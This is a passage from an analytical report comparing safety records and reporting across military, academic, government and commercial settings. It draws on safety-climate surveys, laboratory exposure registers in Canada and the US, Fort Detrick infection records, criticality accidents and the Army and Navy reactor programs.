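Military hospitals help separate these explanations because they combine military organization with medical work. If military organization alone produced good scores, their staff should score better than staff at civilian hospitals. The DoD Inspector General's *DoD's Response to the Patient Safety Elements* (2017) reports that a 2014 review found military hospitals below the national average in seven areas of a standard hospital safety questionnaire. Scores later improved in six of those areas but fell for staffing. This is fairly strong evidence that military organization in general does not explain the aviators' results.

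Evidence from civilian aviation suggests that safety attitudes depend more on profession than on employer. *Measuring Safety Climate in Aviation* (O'Connor, O'Dea and colleagues, 2011), a review of 23 studies, describes an Australian survey of 1,308 pilots that found no significant differences between those who flew scheduled services, charters and jobs such as crop spraying. The investigators concluded that pilots share one professional safety climate, whoever employs them. A study of maintenance workers at four European companies also found a strong professional subculture that was largely independent of the employer. However, the review lists no study that asked naval and airline pilots the same questions, which would be the obvious way to test whether the pattern extends to the military.

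Reluctance to complain is harder to rule out. The Navy's questionnaire was anonymous, but each squadron's results went to its commanding officer, who could compare them with the average for other squadrons, so aviators might have hesitated to make their squadron look bad. Nextgov's *Military Health System Does Not Like Patient Safety Bad News* (2014) reports that reviewers who visited seven military hospitals heard that staff feared punishment for reporting problems. Yet military hospital staff gave below-average scores in their survey, so fear of reporting an incident openly doesn't necessarily lead to flattering answers on a questionnaire. Aviators complained about some things too, and their least favorable answers included those on resources, flying hours, morale and communication up and down the chain of command.

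### Answers given in a hurry

Some of the aviators' good scores may come from people who barely read the questions. O'Connor, Buttrey and colleagues (2011), in *Identifying and Addressing the Limitations of Safety Climate Surveys*, examined 110,014 completed copies of the Navy questionnaire from 2000 to 2009. Aviators rated its 61 statements from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". In 2004 the Navy made the questionnaire compulsory twice a year and after every change of commander.

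From 2006 the Navy recorded how long people took to complete the questionnaire. About half finished in under ten minutes, or less than ten seconds per statement. More than half of completed questionnaires gave the same rating to at least 40 of the 52 statements analyzed, and 8 percent gave the same rating to all 52. Such uniform answers were more common among people who finished quickly, and they became more common over the years.

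For five other statements, such as one about feeling uncomfortable reporting a safety violation, agreement was the unfavorable answer. Unfavorable answers made up 16 percent of replies to these five, compared with about 4.5 percent across the whole questionnaire. O'Connor and colleagues attribute the difference at least partly to confusion. An aviator who clicked "agree" for every statement would give favorable answers to most of them but unfavorable answers to these five. One statement appeared twice in identical words, and the correlation between the two sets of answers was only 0.69, where perfect consistency would give 1.

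Careless answering probably makes the gap between naval aviation and hospitals look larger than it is, but a real difference seems likely. By a rough calculation, 68 percent of aviators would have had to give favorable answers automatically to every question to bring the share of worrying answers down from 17.5 percent to 5.6 percent. This assumes that the other aviators gave worrying answers as often as hospital staff did, and that no hospital worker answered automatically. That is already a large share, and it would have to be larger still because some hospital workers surely rushed too. Compulsion cannot be the whole explanation either, because the 2003 study appeared before the Navy made the survey compulsory and found about the same threefold gap as the later one.

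The laboratory surveys have the opposite weakness because they were voluntary. The 2012 survey was emailed to scientists registered on *Nature*'s website and to research leaders, who were encouraged to pass it on to their staff. People who care about safety may have been more likely to reply, and students who received the link from a supervisor might have felt some pressure to answer favorably. These biases would have little effect on the comparison if they were equally strong in every sector, but with only 120 industry respondents, a few unusually careful companies could have raised industry's score.

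### Whether good scores predict fewer injuries

Safety climate has some connection with safety. *Workplace Safety* (Christian, Bradley and colleagues, 2009) pooled earlier studies and found that safety knowledge and motivation had the strongest links to safe behavior, closely followed by safety climate. *How is safety climate formed?* (He and colleagues, 2019) cites several such analyses in calling climate a robust predictor of safety outcomes. The survey of European aircraft maintenance companies also produced a ranking that agreed with their incident data. Within a single industry, then, a good questionnaire can distinguish some safer workplaces from less safe ones.

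But injuries also affect safety climate. Beus, Payne and colleagues (2010), in *Safety Climate and Injuries*, also pooled earlier studies and found that injuries predicted an organization's safety climate better than its climate predicted injuries. After someone gets hurt, colleagues may rate their employer's attention to safety lower. If so, a low score partly reflects past accidents rather than the risk of future ones.

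The Navy's own data are mixed. A study of 147 squadrons, described in a review by O'Connor and colleagues, found that squadrons had higher climate scores after minor or moderately severe accidents, perhaps because commanders then put more effort into safety. Major accidents had no detectable effect, though there were probably few of them. Two studies of maintenance crews found no significant relationship between climate scores and maintenance incidents. However, *Leadership and Safety Climate* (Adamshick, 2007), which looked more closely at four fighter squadrons, found preliminary signs that a better climate improved safety performance.

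Improving scores on a safety climate survey may not improve behavior to the same degree. Cooper and Phillips (2004) surveyed manufacturing workers at the start of a safety program and again a year later in *Exploratory analysis of the safety climate and safety behavior relationship*. How important workers considered safety training predicted how safely they behaved, but changes in climate scores did not reliably match changes in behavior.

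Military hospitals had weak survey scores in the 2014 review, but a later study found that they did significantly better than hospitals nationwide on seven of nine measures of patient safety, according to Marine Corps Times' *Moving more military patients out of MTFs could cause them 'significant harm'*. The Defense Health Agency (2026), which runs the hospitals, reports that 90 percent of those taking part in an outside grading scheme earned top grades, against 32 percent nationally. The hospitals may have improved since the survey, and military patients may be healthier than average, so the contrast could be smaller than it looks. Even so, ranking hospitals by their staff's answers alone might have placed safer hospitals below less safe ones.

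Disasters are too rare for anyone to have tested statistically whether these questionnaires predict them. A high score may be reasonable evidence that fewer people will burn their hands, but it is much weaker evidence that a laboratory will not release a pathogen.

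## Incident registers in biology laboratories

Some governments require biology laboratories to report accidents that may have exposed staff to a pathogen. Canada's register is the most useful for comparing institutions, because universities, companies and government laboratories all report to it under the same law. The United States has a narrower register for the most dangerous pathogens, and US Army doctors have published a record of infections at the Army's main biodefense laboratory.

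### Canada's register

Canada sorts pathogens into four risk groups. Group 1 microbes should not cause disease in people, while group 4 includes the Ebola virus. Any facility that handles group 2 or above needs a license and must promptly tell the Public Health Agency of Canada when someone has had actual or possible contact with a pathogen. The agency's register of these reports began in late 2015. Nafees, Gauthier and colleagues (2025), in *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2023*, call it broader in scope than the systems of other developed countries, though they work for the agency that runs it.

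*Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2024* (Tran, Gauthier and colleagues, 2025) states that the agency received 185 incident reports that year. Of these, 102 concerned exposures, of which the agency confirmed 71 and ruled out the rest. Typical cases were a needle through a glove, or a culture plate opened on an ordinary bench instead of inside a ventilated safety cabinet. The 71 exposures affected 132 people and led to one confirmed and two suspected laboratory-acquired infections.

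To compare sectors, the agency divides confirmed exposures by active licenses.

| Sector | Licenses, 2024 | Confirmed exposures, 2024 | Exposures per 1,000 licenses, 2024 | Mean yearly rate, 2016–2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic | 221 | 24 | 108.6 | 106.9 |
| Private firms | 523 | 6 | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| Hospitals | 166 | 26 | 156.6 | 106.5 |
| Public health (government) | 42 | 11 | 261.9 | 165.3 |
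| Veterinary (government) | 17 | 3 | 176.5 | 123.7 |
| Environmental health (government) | 33 | 0 | 0 | 10.5 |
| Other government | 48 | 1 | 20.8 | 36.7 |

The academic rate in 2024 was about 9.5 times the private rate, and the averages for the previous eight years differ by almost the same factor. The ratio varies a lot from year to year. In 2023 it was nearly 20, with 32 confirmed exposures on 216 licenses at universities and four on 533 at firms. The 2024 counts were small, 24 at universities and six at firms, so the underlying ratio that year could plausibly have been anywhere from 4 to 28, but chance alone is very unlikely to explain the gap.

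The register has no military category. Each license holder chooses one sector, so a Canadian defense laboratory would presumably appear under "other government", along with various federal, provincial and municipal laboratories. That category's low rate therefore cannot show how safe military laboratories are.

### How much of the gap is real

A license is a poor measure of activity because one university license may cover many laboratories, while a small company may need a license for a single room. The register does not record how many people work under each license, so nobody can calculate a rate per worker from it. If university and company workers faced the same risk, the average university license would have to cover 9.5 times as many workers to produce the 2024 gap. For example, if the average company license covered ten people, the average university license would have to cover 95,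 which is a large difference but not an absurd one for a campus.

Counting people instead of incidents shrinks the gap. In 2024 the six exposures at firms affected 24 people and the 24 at universities affected 19, so the number of people affected per license was less than twice as high at universities. That year was unusual, since the rate at universities in 2023 was about 16 times the rate at firms. *Affected Persons in Laboratory Exposures to Human Pathogens and Toxins in Canada* (Tran, Abalos and colleagues, 2026) reports 193 people affected at universities and 100 at firms from 2016 to 2024. If the license numbers for 2024 were typical of the whole period, universities had between four and five times as many affected people per license as firms. Incidents are the better measure of how often something goes wrong, because the number of people affected depends partly on how many were in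 the room.

Universities and firms also do different work, but this would explain the whole gap only if nearly 90 percent of university exposures came from tasks that firms never perform. The most obvious candidate is research on live animals, which bite, scratch and jerk away from needles, and it accounted for 30 percent of the people affected at universities. Leaving out 30 percent of university exposures would lower the 2024 rate to about 76 per 1,000 licenses, still more than six times the rate for firms. The three most common pathogens in firms' reported exposures all belonged to risk group 3, whereas the most common at universities was *Staphylococcus aureus*, a group 2 bacterium, so firms' exposures did not involve milder pathogens.

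Even so, the government laboratories show how much the type of work can matter. From 2016 to 2023, the mean incident rate at public health laboratories was nearly 16 times the rate at environmental health laboratories, a larger difference than that between universities and firms. Public health staff often culture patients' samples before anyone knows which pathogen is in them.

Firms may also report a smaller share of their exposures. Suppose firms and universities had the same true exposure rate in 2024. If universities reported every exposure, firms had about 57 and reported six of them, or 11 percent. If universities reported half of theirs, firms reported about 5 percent.

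In Tran and colleagues' figures, 4 of the 100 people affected at firms had confirmed, suspected or antibody-detected infections, compared with 13 of the 193 at universities. An illness is usually harder to hide than a splash, so if firms reported infections but concealed more minor exposures than universities did, infections should make up a larger share of firms' reported cases. The figures give no sign of this, though the numbers are small and a firm could hide infections too.

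None of these explanations seems likely to explain the whole gap by itself, but together they could. Suppose that university licenses cover three times as many workers, that university work is one and a half times as risky per worker, and that firms report half as large a share of their exposures as universities do. The apparent gap would then be ninefold (3 × 1.5 × 2) even if both were equally careful. These assumptions are all believable, so the ninefold figure almost certainly exaggerates the difference in safety, though universities may still be somewhat less safe.

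Another comparison does not rely on license counts. Among people affected at universities, about a quarter or more were in incidents that involved missing, unsuitable or failed protective equipment, compared with fewer than one in ten at firms. This agrees with the 2012 laboratory survey, but a few large incidents could have distorted the figure for firms. People affected at firms also received more follow-up care on average, such as medical consultations and preventive drugs. Tran and colleagues consider this a possible sign of stronger safety culture, but caution that it may instead reflect the pathogens involved or access to company doctors. A quarter of those affected at firms received no care.

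The accidents in Canada's register were small. According to *Laboratory-acquired infections in Canada from 2016 to 2021*, none of the nine confirmed infections in that period spread to anyone else. A sector with many small accidents is not necessarily the one most likely to start an outbreak.

### Select agents in the United States

American law controls "select agents", which are pathogens and toxins, such as anthrax, Ebola and ricin, that could severely threaten people, animals or plants. Two government departments run the Federal Select Agent Program, which inspects laboratories that handle these agents and denies access to anyone who fails an FBI records check. In its annual report for 2024, the program counts 230 registered bodies and sorts them by owner. The number of bodies in each row below is approximate because it comes from the program's rounded percentages.

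| Owner | Share of registered bodies | Approximate number | Access approvals | Approvals per body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic | 36% | 83 | 3,517 | 42 |
| State or local government | 29% | 67 | 972 | 15 |
| Commercial | 17% | 39 | 1,221 | 31 |
| Federal government | 13% | 30 | 2,763 | 92 |
| Private nonprofit | 5% | 12 | 752 | 65 |

These figures offer a rough check on the Canadian rates. The average academic body has only about 1.4 times as many approved people as the average company. If Canadian licenses followed the same pattern, differences in size would explain little of the ninefold gap. But Canadian licenses also cover ordinary work with common bacteria, which probably involves many more people on a campus than work with select agents does, so the ratio in Canada could be much higher.

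Laboratories reported 273 releases of select agents in 2024. The program counts as a release any exposure of a worker, or any escape beyond the primary barriers, such as a spill outside a safety cabinet. Registered bodies filed 83 of the reports, and the other 190 came from unregistered laboratories, mostly ones that test samples for disease. Staff there may handle a culture on an open bench and learn only later that it contains a select agent. These laboratories also accounted for 876 of the 945 people who received medical monitoring or treatment, and nobody fell ill.

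Many releases therefore seem to happen where nobody expected a dangerous pathogen. The program doesn't break down releases by owner, so readers can't tell whether universities, companies or federal laboratories have more of them for their size. The American figures give the number of approved people for each type of owner but omit incidents, while the Canadian figures include incidents but lack a count of people. Either country could publish a rate per worker by adding one column to its tables.

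Even a breakdown by owner would not isolate the military, because the federal category combines Army laboratories with civilian ones, such as those of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Federal bodies also do more of the most dangerous work. They run five of the eight registered sites with maximum-containment laboratories, where staff work in sealed suits or at sealed cabinets. Universities run two, a nonprofit runs one and companies run none.

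The program received no reports of theft in 2024 and nine reports of losses. One laboratory later recovered its missing material, and the other eight losses resulted from poor record-keeping. This is mildly reassuring about security, although an inventory might not reveal the theft of a few drops from a vial.

According to the program, no laboratory worker has died from work with select agents in a regulated laboratory since 2003. That statement does not cover deaths from strains that the rules exempt. Tran and colleagues mention an American researcher who died in 2009 of plague caught in a laboratory from a weakened, exempt strain.

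The rules also leave out many near misses. Klotz (2019), in *Supplementary material for "Human error in high-biocontainment labs"*, explains that laboratories need not report a spill to the program if it happened inside a safety cabinet or the worker's protective equipment prevented exposure. This sensibly limits paperwork, but it discards useful warnings.

The program's count also missed some serious incidents. It identified ten cases between 2003 and 2015 in which laboratories failed to kill a pathogen completely before treating it as harmless. Congress's auditors at the Government Accountability Office found another 11. The reporting form did not ask laboratories to identify such failures, so they may well have reported the events without the program recognizing them as failures of this kind.

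### The Army's infection record at Fort Detrick

The best published record for a military laboratory comes from the US Army Medical Research Institute of Infectious Diseases at Fort Detrick, Maryland, which develops defenses against biological weapons. Rusnak, Kortepeter and colleagues (2004), in *Experience in the medical management of potential laboratory exposures*, reviewed the institute's records from 1989 to 2002. In that period, doctors evaluated 234 people for possible exposure to 289 infectious agents and confirmed five infections, one each of glanders, Q fever, vaccinia, chikungunya and Venezuelan equine encephalitis.

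Five infections in 14 years is a low number for a place that handles such pathogens every day. Calculating a rate requires the size of the workforce at risk, but the 234 people were only those whom doctors evaluated. For illustration, an average of 200 people at risk would give one infection for every 560 years of work, and 500 would give one for every 1,400. There is no matching series for a university or company that studies the same pathogens, so there would be little to compare even an exact rate with.

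Fort Detrick was once far more dangerous. The National Research Council's *Evaluation of the Health and Safety Risks* (2010) lists infections there by decade:

| Decade | Infections |
|---|---|
| 1940s | 128 |
| 1950s | 205 |
| 1960s | 42 |
| 1970s | 11 |
| 1980s | 3 |
| 1990s | 3, plus 3 toxin poisonings |
| 2000s | 3 |

The Council attributes the decline to better equipment, engineering and working practices. Vaccinating staff also contributed, as did the closure of the United States' offensive weapons program in 1969, which ended much of the riskiest work. *Risk of occupationally acquired illnesses from biological threat agents* (Rusnak, Kortepeter and colleagues, 2004) examined illness records from the weapons program to separate these effects. Protective measures and training prevented most infections with anthrax, glanders and plague, which take a relatively large dose to cause illness.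 They were not enough against tularemia, which infected about 15 workers a year until a vaccine became available and about one a year afterward. Q fever fell from 3.4 cases a year to none.

Many of those vaccines were experimental and hard for other laboratories to get. In the 1989–2002 series, 78 percent of the people evaluated had been vaccinated. The low number of infections is therefore evidence of good medical protection as well as careful habits. A university with equally careful staff but no vaccines might have had more infections.

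The published counts also disagree. The Council's figures for the 1940s through the 1960s add up to 375 infections, but a news release from the institute (USAMRIID) gives 452 for 1943 to 1969. The Council also lists a plague infection in the 1990s that is not among Rusnak and colleagues' five. Different definitions may explain this, but adding one case to a total of five raises the rate by a fifth.

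The institute's doctors learned of two infections late. In 2000 a scientist who had worked without gloves caught glanders, the first known human case in the country since 1945. He went to a doctor outside the military system and did not say what he worked on, which delayed the diagnosis. In 2009 a researcher with tularemia assumed she had caught her children's illness and went to an ordinary military clinic about a week after falling ill. Neither infected anyone else. If either had recovered without treatment, the case might never have entered the record.

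The infection series is weaker evidence about security. It does not include the anthrax letters of 2001, which infected 22 people and killed five. Investigators traced the spores to the institute and suspected one of its own scientists. The series also does not cover the institute's discovery in 2009 of more than 9,000 vials that were not in its inventory database, many of which departing scientists had left in freezers. The CDC suspended the institute's select agent research in 2019 despite the low number of infections.

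One review, by a task force of the Defense Science Board in 2009, compared the military directly with other sectors. The task force considered 22 laboratories and, according to the National Research Council, found safety and security at Defense Department laboratories as good as or better than at academic, industrial and other federal laboratories of similar size. The board advises the Pentagon, so it was judging its own department. At the time, the Army's laboratory at Dugway, Utah, was already sending out live anthrax by mistake, and nobody noticed until 2015. The review is some evidence that military laboratories had good procedures, but it did not show that those procedures worked.

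### Incidents that go unreported

Registers include only the incidents that people report. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* (Manheim and Lewis, 2022) describes why people at every level may keep quiet. Workers expect blame even when they took every precaution, laboratories fear losing money, and governments fear embarrassment. Secrecy makes it easier not to report incidents, especially in a weapons program that international law forbids.

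Manheim and Lewis compiled 71 accidents and deliberate releases from journals, news stories and government documents. An earlier review of the medical literature had included only three of them. Campaigners at the Sunshine Project used public records requests to uncover American incidents from 2003 to 2006, many of which were missing from the select agent program's reports for the same years. Because these separate lists overlap so little, many more incidents probably appear on none of them.

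Biosafety officers, who oversee safety in biology laboratories, can help explain why some accidents go unreported. Manheim's *Results of a 2020 Survey on Reporting Requirements and Practices* covers 60 officers, who worked with more than 5,000 laboratory staff. They answered questions about what their laboratories must report and why people do or do not report it. Their answers describe rules and motives, but they do not show how many accidents are hidden, because an officer may never hear of an accident that a worker conceals.

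Comparing workers' private accounts with official records gives a better estimate of underreporting. At a Brazilian public institute that breeds laboratory animals, 13 of the 29 accidents that workers described (45 percent) had no official report, according to *Evaluation of underreporting occupational accidents among workers who handle laboratory animals*. In *Quantifying the magnitude of hazardous incidents among laboratory staff in Kenya*, 63 percent of the health laboratory staff who had had an incident said they reported it, and sharps injuries were more likely to be reported than other kinds. *A Review of Laboratory-Acquired Infections in the Asia-Pacific* cites an older American finding that only 64 percent of known laboratory infections had been published.

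These studies cover few people and differ in what they count as a report, but all suggest that a third to a half of incidents can easily go unreported. Underreporting on that scale would not by itself explain the gap between Canadian firms and universities. If Canadian firms reported only 55 percent of their exposures, as the Brazilian workers did, and universities reported all of theirs, the university rate would still be about five times as high.

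It is not clear which sector reports least. Tran and colleagues say nobody can determine the extent of under-reporting by sector in Canada. Many junior researchers in the 2012 survey had hidden injuries from their supervisors, so university figures could be too low as well. *Bridging biosafety and biosecurity gaps*, a 2024 survey of 541 biosafety and biosecurity professionals, linked larger safety teams to more effective ways of reporting rule-breaking. Large institutions may therefore look worse than small ones partly because they have more safety staff to notice incidents.

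A list of American laboratory accidents built from reports to the National Institutes of Health (NIH) would consist mostly of university accidents, whatever the true risk at companies. The NIH funds much academic biology, requires reports of accidents with genetically altered material, and can withdraw funding from institutions that do not comply. *Reporting all biosafety errors could improve labs worldwide* points out that private and corporate laboratories face fewer requirements. Even funded laboratories have reported to the NIH only sporadically, according to Klotz.

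*Improving U.S. Biosafety and Biosecurity* proposes a reporting system for select agents like the one in commercial aviation, which lets pilots report mistakes without punishment. Such a system would encourage people to report mistakes they know about, but some infected workers never notice an accident. In Canada, the route of exposure was unknown for 31 percent of infected people, compared with 10 percent of those who were exposed but not infected. Of the 11 infections Klotz found in NIH incident reports from 2004 to 2017, eight had no known cause. Regular blood tests can catch some of these infections, so a laboratory that tests its staff every year may record more infections than an equally safe one that finds them only when staff fall ill.

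## Accident records in nuclear and chemical work

Some nuclear accidents are easier to reconstruct than infections because a burst of radiation sets off alarms and leaves products that chemists can measure. *A Review of Criticality Accidents* (McLaughlin, Monahan and colleagues, 2000), written by American and Russian specialists, describes 60 such accidents, many at secret weapons plants. Chemistry has no comparable list, and the best-known figure comparing universities with companies is based on a mistake.

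### Criticality accidents

Atoms of uranium-235 and plutonium can split when a neutron hits them, and each split releases two or three more neutrons. In a small amount of material, most of these neutrons escape and the reaction dies out. If on average one neutron from each split splits another atom, the chain reaction sustains itself and the material is "critical". A criticality accident is an unintended or runaway chain reaction. It gives off heat and radiation, often with a flash of light, and can deliver a fatal dose to anyone within arm's length. In a liquid, heat and gas bubbles soon spread out the material and weaken the reaction, so there is no nuclear explosion.

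The same quantity of solution may be safe in a narrow pipe but critical in a wide tank, because neutrons escape more easily from the pipe. In December 1958, a tank one meter wide at Los Alamos held a layer of plutonium-rich solvent 203 millimeters thick, which would have gone critical at about 210 millimeters. When the stirrer started, it briefly thickened the middle of the layer enough to make it critical, and the operator looking into the tank received a radiation dose that killed him 36 hours later. The laboratory's safety committee had reviewed the area about a month earlier. The laboratory already planned to replace the wide tanks with narrow pipes, but it considered the existing controls good enough for another six to eight months because they had worked for seven years.

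Of the 60 accidents, 22 happened in plants that processed nuclear material, where any chain reaction was unexpected. The other 38 happened in experiments or research reactors, where staff deliberately worked close to the critical point. The table lists the 22 plant accidents by operator.

| Who ran the plant | 1950s | 1960s | 1970s | 1980s | 1990s | Total | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
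| Soviet or Russian state | 3 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 13 | 5 |
| Contractors for the US government | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 1 |
| British state | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Private firms | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

States owned 20 of the 22 plants, but they also owned most of the plutonium and highly enriched uranium. Nobody has published the tonnage processed or the hours worked at each type of plant, so readers cannot calculate an incident rate from the table. Private firms had only two accidents, at a Rhode Island fuel plant in 1964 and at Tokaimura in Japan in 1999, but these caused a third of the deaths. In both, workers poured concentrated uranium solution by hand into a wide vessel meant for something else. The Rhode Island plant had been open for 131 days without a visit from its regulator.

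The list also shows how badly secrecy can distort a comparison. The previous edition, from 1989, included no Russian accidents, and the 2000 edition added 19. A reader in 1989 could have concluded that Soviet plants had no accidents. The current list still omits accidents on Soviet submarines, such as one that killed ten people during refueling near Vladivostok in 1985, so its military record is incomplete.

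Around 1960, the United States and the Soviet Union each had about one criticality accident a year at their plants. The rate then fell to about one every ten years. Both countries hired criticality specialists, wrote standards and replaced wide vessels with narrow ones. Before the first Soviet accident, nearly all Soviet process vessels had unsafe shapes because those shapes allowed more output. By 1968, the plants had replaced more than 95 percent of them. According to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Criticality Accidents in the Workplace* (2020), the last American accident was in 1978 and the last reported anywhere was in 1999. Although the two countries were rivals with very different political systems, both waited until people had died before adopting much the same safety measures at about the same time.

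McLaughlin and colleagues found more than one cause behind every plant accident, and equipment failure was never the main one. In 13 of the 22 accidents, their accounts describe someone breaking a procedure, an order or the terms of a license. In eight, material leaked, moved or built up unnoticed without any clear violation. In the last, a supervisor recorded a tenth of the true uranium content, and the laboratory then reported a result for the wrong vessel, which seemed to confirm the incorrect figure. Rule-breaking appears in nine of the 13 Soviet and Russian accidents, two of the six at American government plants and both of those at private firms. The difference between the two countries is weak evidence, because the Russian accounts are longer and have more room for such details.

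Some of the violations were attempts to hide a problem. In 1960 an engineer at Mayak, a Soviet plutonium plant, changed a log to show that a vessel holding 682 grams held the permitted 400. In 1968 a supervisor there found too much plutonium in a tank and had workers drain some of it into improvised containers. A chain reaction severely injured one of them. The supervisor then tricked a radiation officer into leaving, went back in alone and set off a larger chain reaction. He died about a month later. McLaughlin and colleagues blame at least one death on a supervisor's eagerness to fix a problem before management found out, and they recommend rules that encourage people to report their own mistakes. This supports Sagan's view that strict discipline can give people reasons to conceal errors.

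### Two military reactor programs

No accident on the list killed more people than the SL-1 reactor accident of January 3, 1961, which killed three servicemen at the National Reactor Testing Station in Idaho. SL-1 was a small prototype of a reactor the US Army hoped to use at remote Arctic radar stations. After a holiday shutdown, the men were reconnecting its control rods, which control the reaction by absorbing neutrons. The job required lifting the central rod about four inches by hand, but someone raised it about 20 inches. Power surged within thousandths of a second, water flashed to steam, and the reactor vessel jumped about nine feet.

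Investigators never established why the rod rose so far, but the design made this lethal because withdrawing that one rod was enough to start a chain reaction. Rods had been sticking for months, and neutron-absorbing strips in the core had deteriorated. No engineer was supervising the night shift. Responsibility was also divided. The Atomic Energy Commission owned the reactor, one of its laboratories had designed it, the company Combustion Engineering ran it under contract, and the military supplied the crew.

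The US Navy was running a prototype submarine reactor at the same testing station. Its program put nearly everything under one technical authority. The Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program (2025) describes a small headquarters that controls research, design, construction, testing, operation, maintenance and disposal, as well as the selection, training and assignment of personnel. Admiral Hyman Rickover led the program for more than three decades. Directors now normally serve for eight years, so a director who accepts a shortcut is likely to still be in charge when its consequences appear.

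Even this program is only partly military. According to NNSA's *Powering the Navy*, the government owns the program's two main laboratories, Bettis and Knolls, but a contractor runs them. Some of the credit for the program's success therefore goes to contractors working for a customer with enough expertise to check their work.

Rickover personally interviewed prospective officers, as have later directors. Trainees spend about six months in classrooms and another six at a working training reactor. They must then qualify again on their own ship's equipment before standing watch alone. Examiners from outside the ship put crews through drills. Ships report small faults and departures from procedure to headquarters, which can spot patterns that no single crew would see. Rickover also insisted on personal responsibility. The American Nuclear Society's *Access anywhere, anytime* quotes his saying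 that people may share responsibility with others, but "your portion is not diminished".

These practices address several of the weaknesses behind SL-1. One office can order a design change and rewrite the related training. Constant qualification makes crews less likely to improvise on unfamiliar equipment. If headquarters hears about a sticking control rod early, it can order repairs before anyone has to work around the problem. The board that investigated the loss of the shuttle *Columbia* cited the Navy's program as a model for NASA.

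At the end of 2025, the US Navy had 69 nuclear-powered submarines and 12 nuclear-powered aircraft carriers (US Navy, *Environmental Monitoring and Disposal of Radioactive Wastes from U.S. Naval Nuclear-Powered Ships*, 2026). The Canadian Record's *Texas Panhandle Native Retires as Navy Master Chief* gives the latest total for the Navy's nuclear propulsion program as 273 reactors and more than 7,700 reactor-years. According to a summary published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2017), the program had never had a nuclear accident or a release of radioactivity that would affect human health. The head of the National Nuclear Security Administration has said that no member of the program has exceeded federal limits on radiation exposure.

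The Army ran eight reactors for fewer than 100 reactor-years in total. If the Army and Navy programs had faced the same risk per reactor-year, the chance that their single fatal reactor accident would happen in the Army's program would have been less than one in 75. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the accident happened at SL-1, an early prototype. But the Navy ran early prototypes too, and the gap is probably too large to be luck.

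The naval record has limits. Its numbers come from the program or from other parts of the government, and the civilian regulator does not license warship reactors. In 2007 the Navy found that sailors on the submarine USS *Hampton* had skipped checks of the reactor's water chemistry and falsified the records. In 2014 it expelled dozens of sailors for cheating on qualification tests at a training reactor in South Carolina. The claim of no nuclear accidents also excludes the submarines *Thresher* and *Scorpion*, which sank in the 1960s with 228 people aboard. *Thresher* probably sank after flooding and a reactor shutdown left it without the power to surface. But a reactor accident that harmed a port or irradiated a whole crew would have been very hard to hide, so the claim is believable.

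Military organization alone cannot explain the US Navy's record, because the Soviet navy had several fatal reactor accidents. After a coolant leak on the submarine K-19 in 1961, crew members improvised a repair in intense radiation, and eight of them died within weeks. Both navies had ranks, secrecy and military discipline, but the American program also had a technical office that could reject a ship it considered unsafe.

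### Three Mile Island and the industry's own inspectors

Commercial power companies owned the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The 1979 accident there ruined a new reactor but released little radiation, and studies have found no clear health effects among people living nearby. A failure to share information contributed to the accident. In 1977 the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where operators also cut back the emergency water before they recognized the problem. An engineer at the company that had built both reactors urged it to give operators clearer instructions, but the warning did not reach Three Mile Island in time.

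By the end of 1979, the power companies had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. They had a commercial reason, since another accident at any plant could have turned the public or Congress against all of them. INPO's teams, which include experienced staff from other companies, spend weeks watching people work and then grade the plant. INPO keeps the grades from the public but shares them with the companies' chief executives, who meet every year and learn which of their peers are doing badly.

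INPO also has some financial leverage, because the industry's mutual insurer requires members to belong to INPO and considers INPO's grades when it sets premiums. The companies it covers own the insurer, so each helps pay for the others' accidents. This partly corrects the liability problem described earlier, in which a firm has little financial reason to prevent damage greater than its own worth.

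In 1980 a typical American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year, and by the late 1990s it had fewer than one. Each shutdown strains equipment and tests the safety systems, so the fall is good evidence that plants became better run. It is weaker evidence that INPO caused the improvement, because federal regulators also tightened their rules after the accident. Shutdowns also cost money, so companies would have wanted fewer anyway.

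*Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) concludes that industry consortia have been key to improving safety in nuclear power and aviation. But companies could ignore pressure from their peers. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the nuclear industry's own inspection body, criticized the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but the plant's owner made major changes only after the federal regulator closed it in 1987 because operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO seems to have been most effective when backed by a regulator that could close a plant.

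American commercial reactors have run for roughly 5,000 reactor-years with one large core melt. At that rate, the Navy's 7,700 reactor-years would have produced about one and a half on average, with about a one in five chance of none. The two records are compatible with similar risks of a core melt. Naval reactors are also much smaller and seldom run at full power for long, so their risk could be lower even with equally careful crews.

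### Research reactors

About two dozen American universities have a reactor on campus, and none has had an accident that seriously harmed the public. Much of this record is due to the reactors' design. Most produce less than a thousandth of the heat of a power station, so they have much less radioactive material to release and are far easier to cool. Many use a fuel that weakens the chain reaction as it warms. This stops a sudden surge without any action by the operator, so students can learn on these reactors safely even though they make mistakes.

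None of the 38 experimental and research-reactor accidents on McLaughlin and colleagues' list happened on a university campus, but 12 happened at Los Alamos, which the University of California ran for the government. In August 1945, a scientist there was stacking metal blocks around a plutonium core by hand when one slipped and set off a fatal burst of radiation. Nine months later, another scientist was showing colleagues a similar experiment with the same core, using a screwdriver to hold up one side of a metal shell. The shell dropped, and the resulting burst killed him and irradiated seven others. Los Alamos later put a quarter of a mile between operators and its critical experiments, and nobody died in its eight later experimental accidents.

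Keeping people at a distance therefore improved safety more than the first death had. The two fatal experiments also make it hard to attribute the clean campus record to university management, since a university managed the laboratory where they took place. Universities ran low-powered teaching reactors safely, but one also let its scientists handle a bomb core with a screwdriver. Wartime urgency may explain the first accident, but the second happened after the war had ended.

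The campus record also covers accidents but not theft. Many campus reactors once ran on highly enriched uranium, some of it suitable for a bomb, in buildings with much lighter security than a weapons plant. The government has since helped most of them switch to fuel that would be useless for a bomb.

### Chemical weapons and Bhopal

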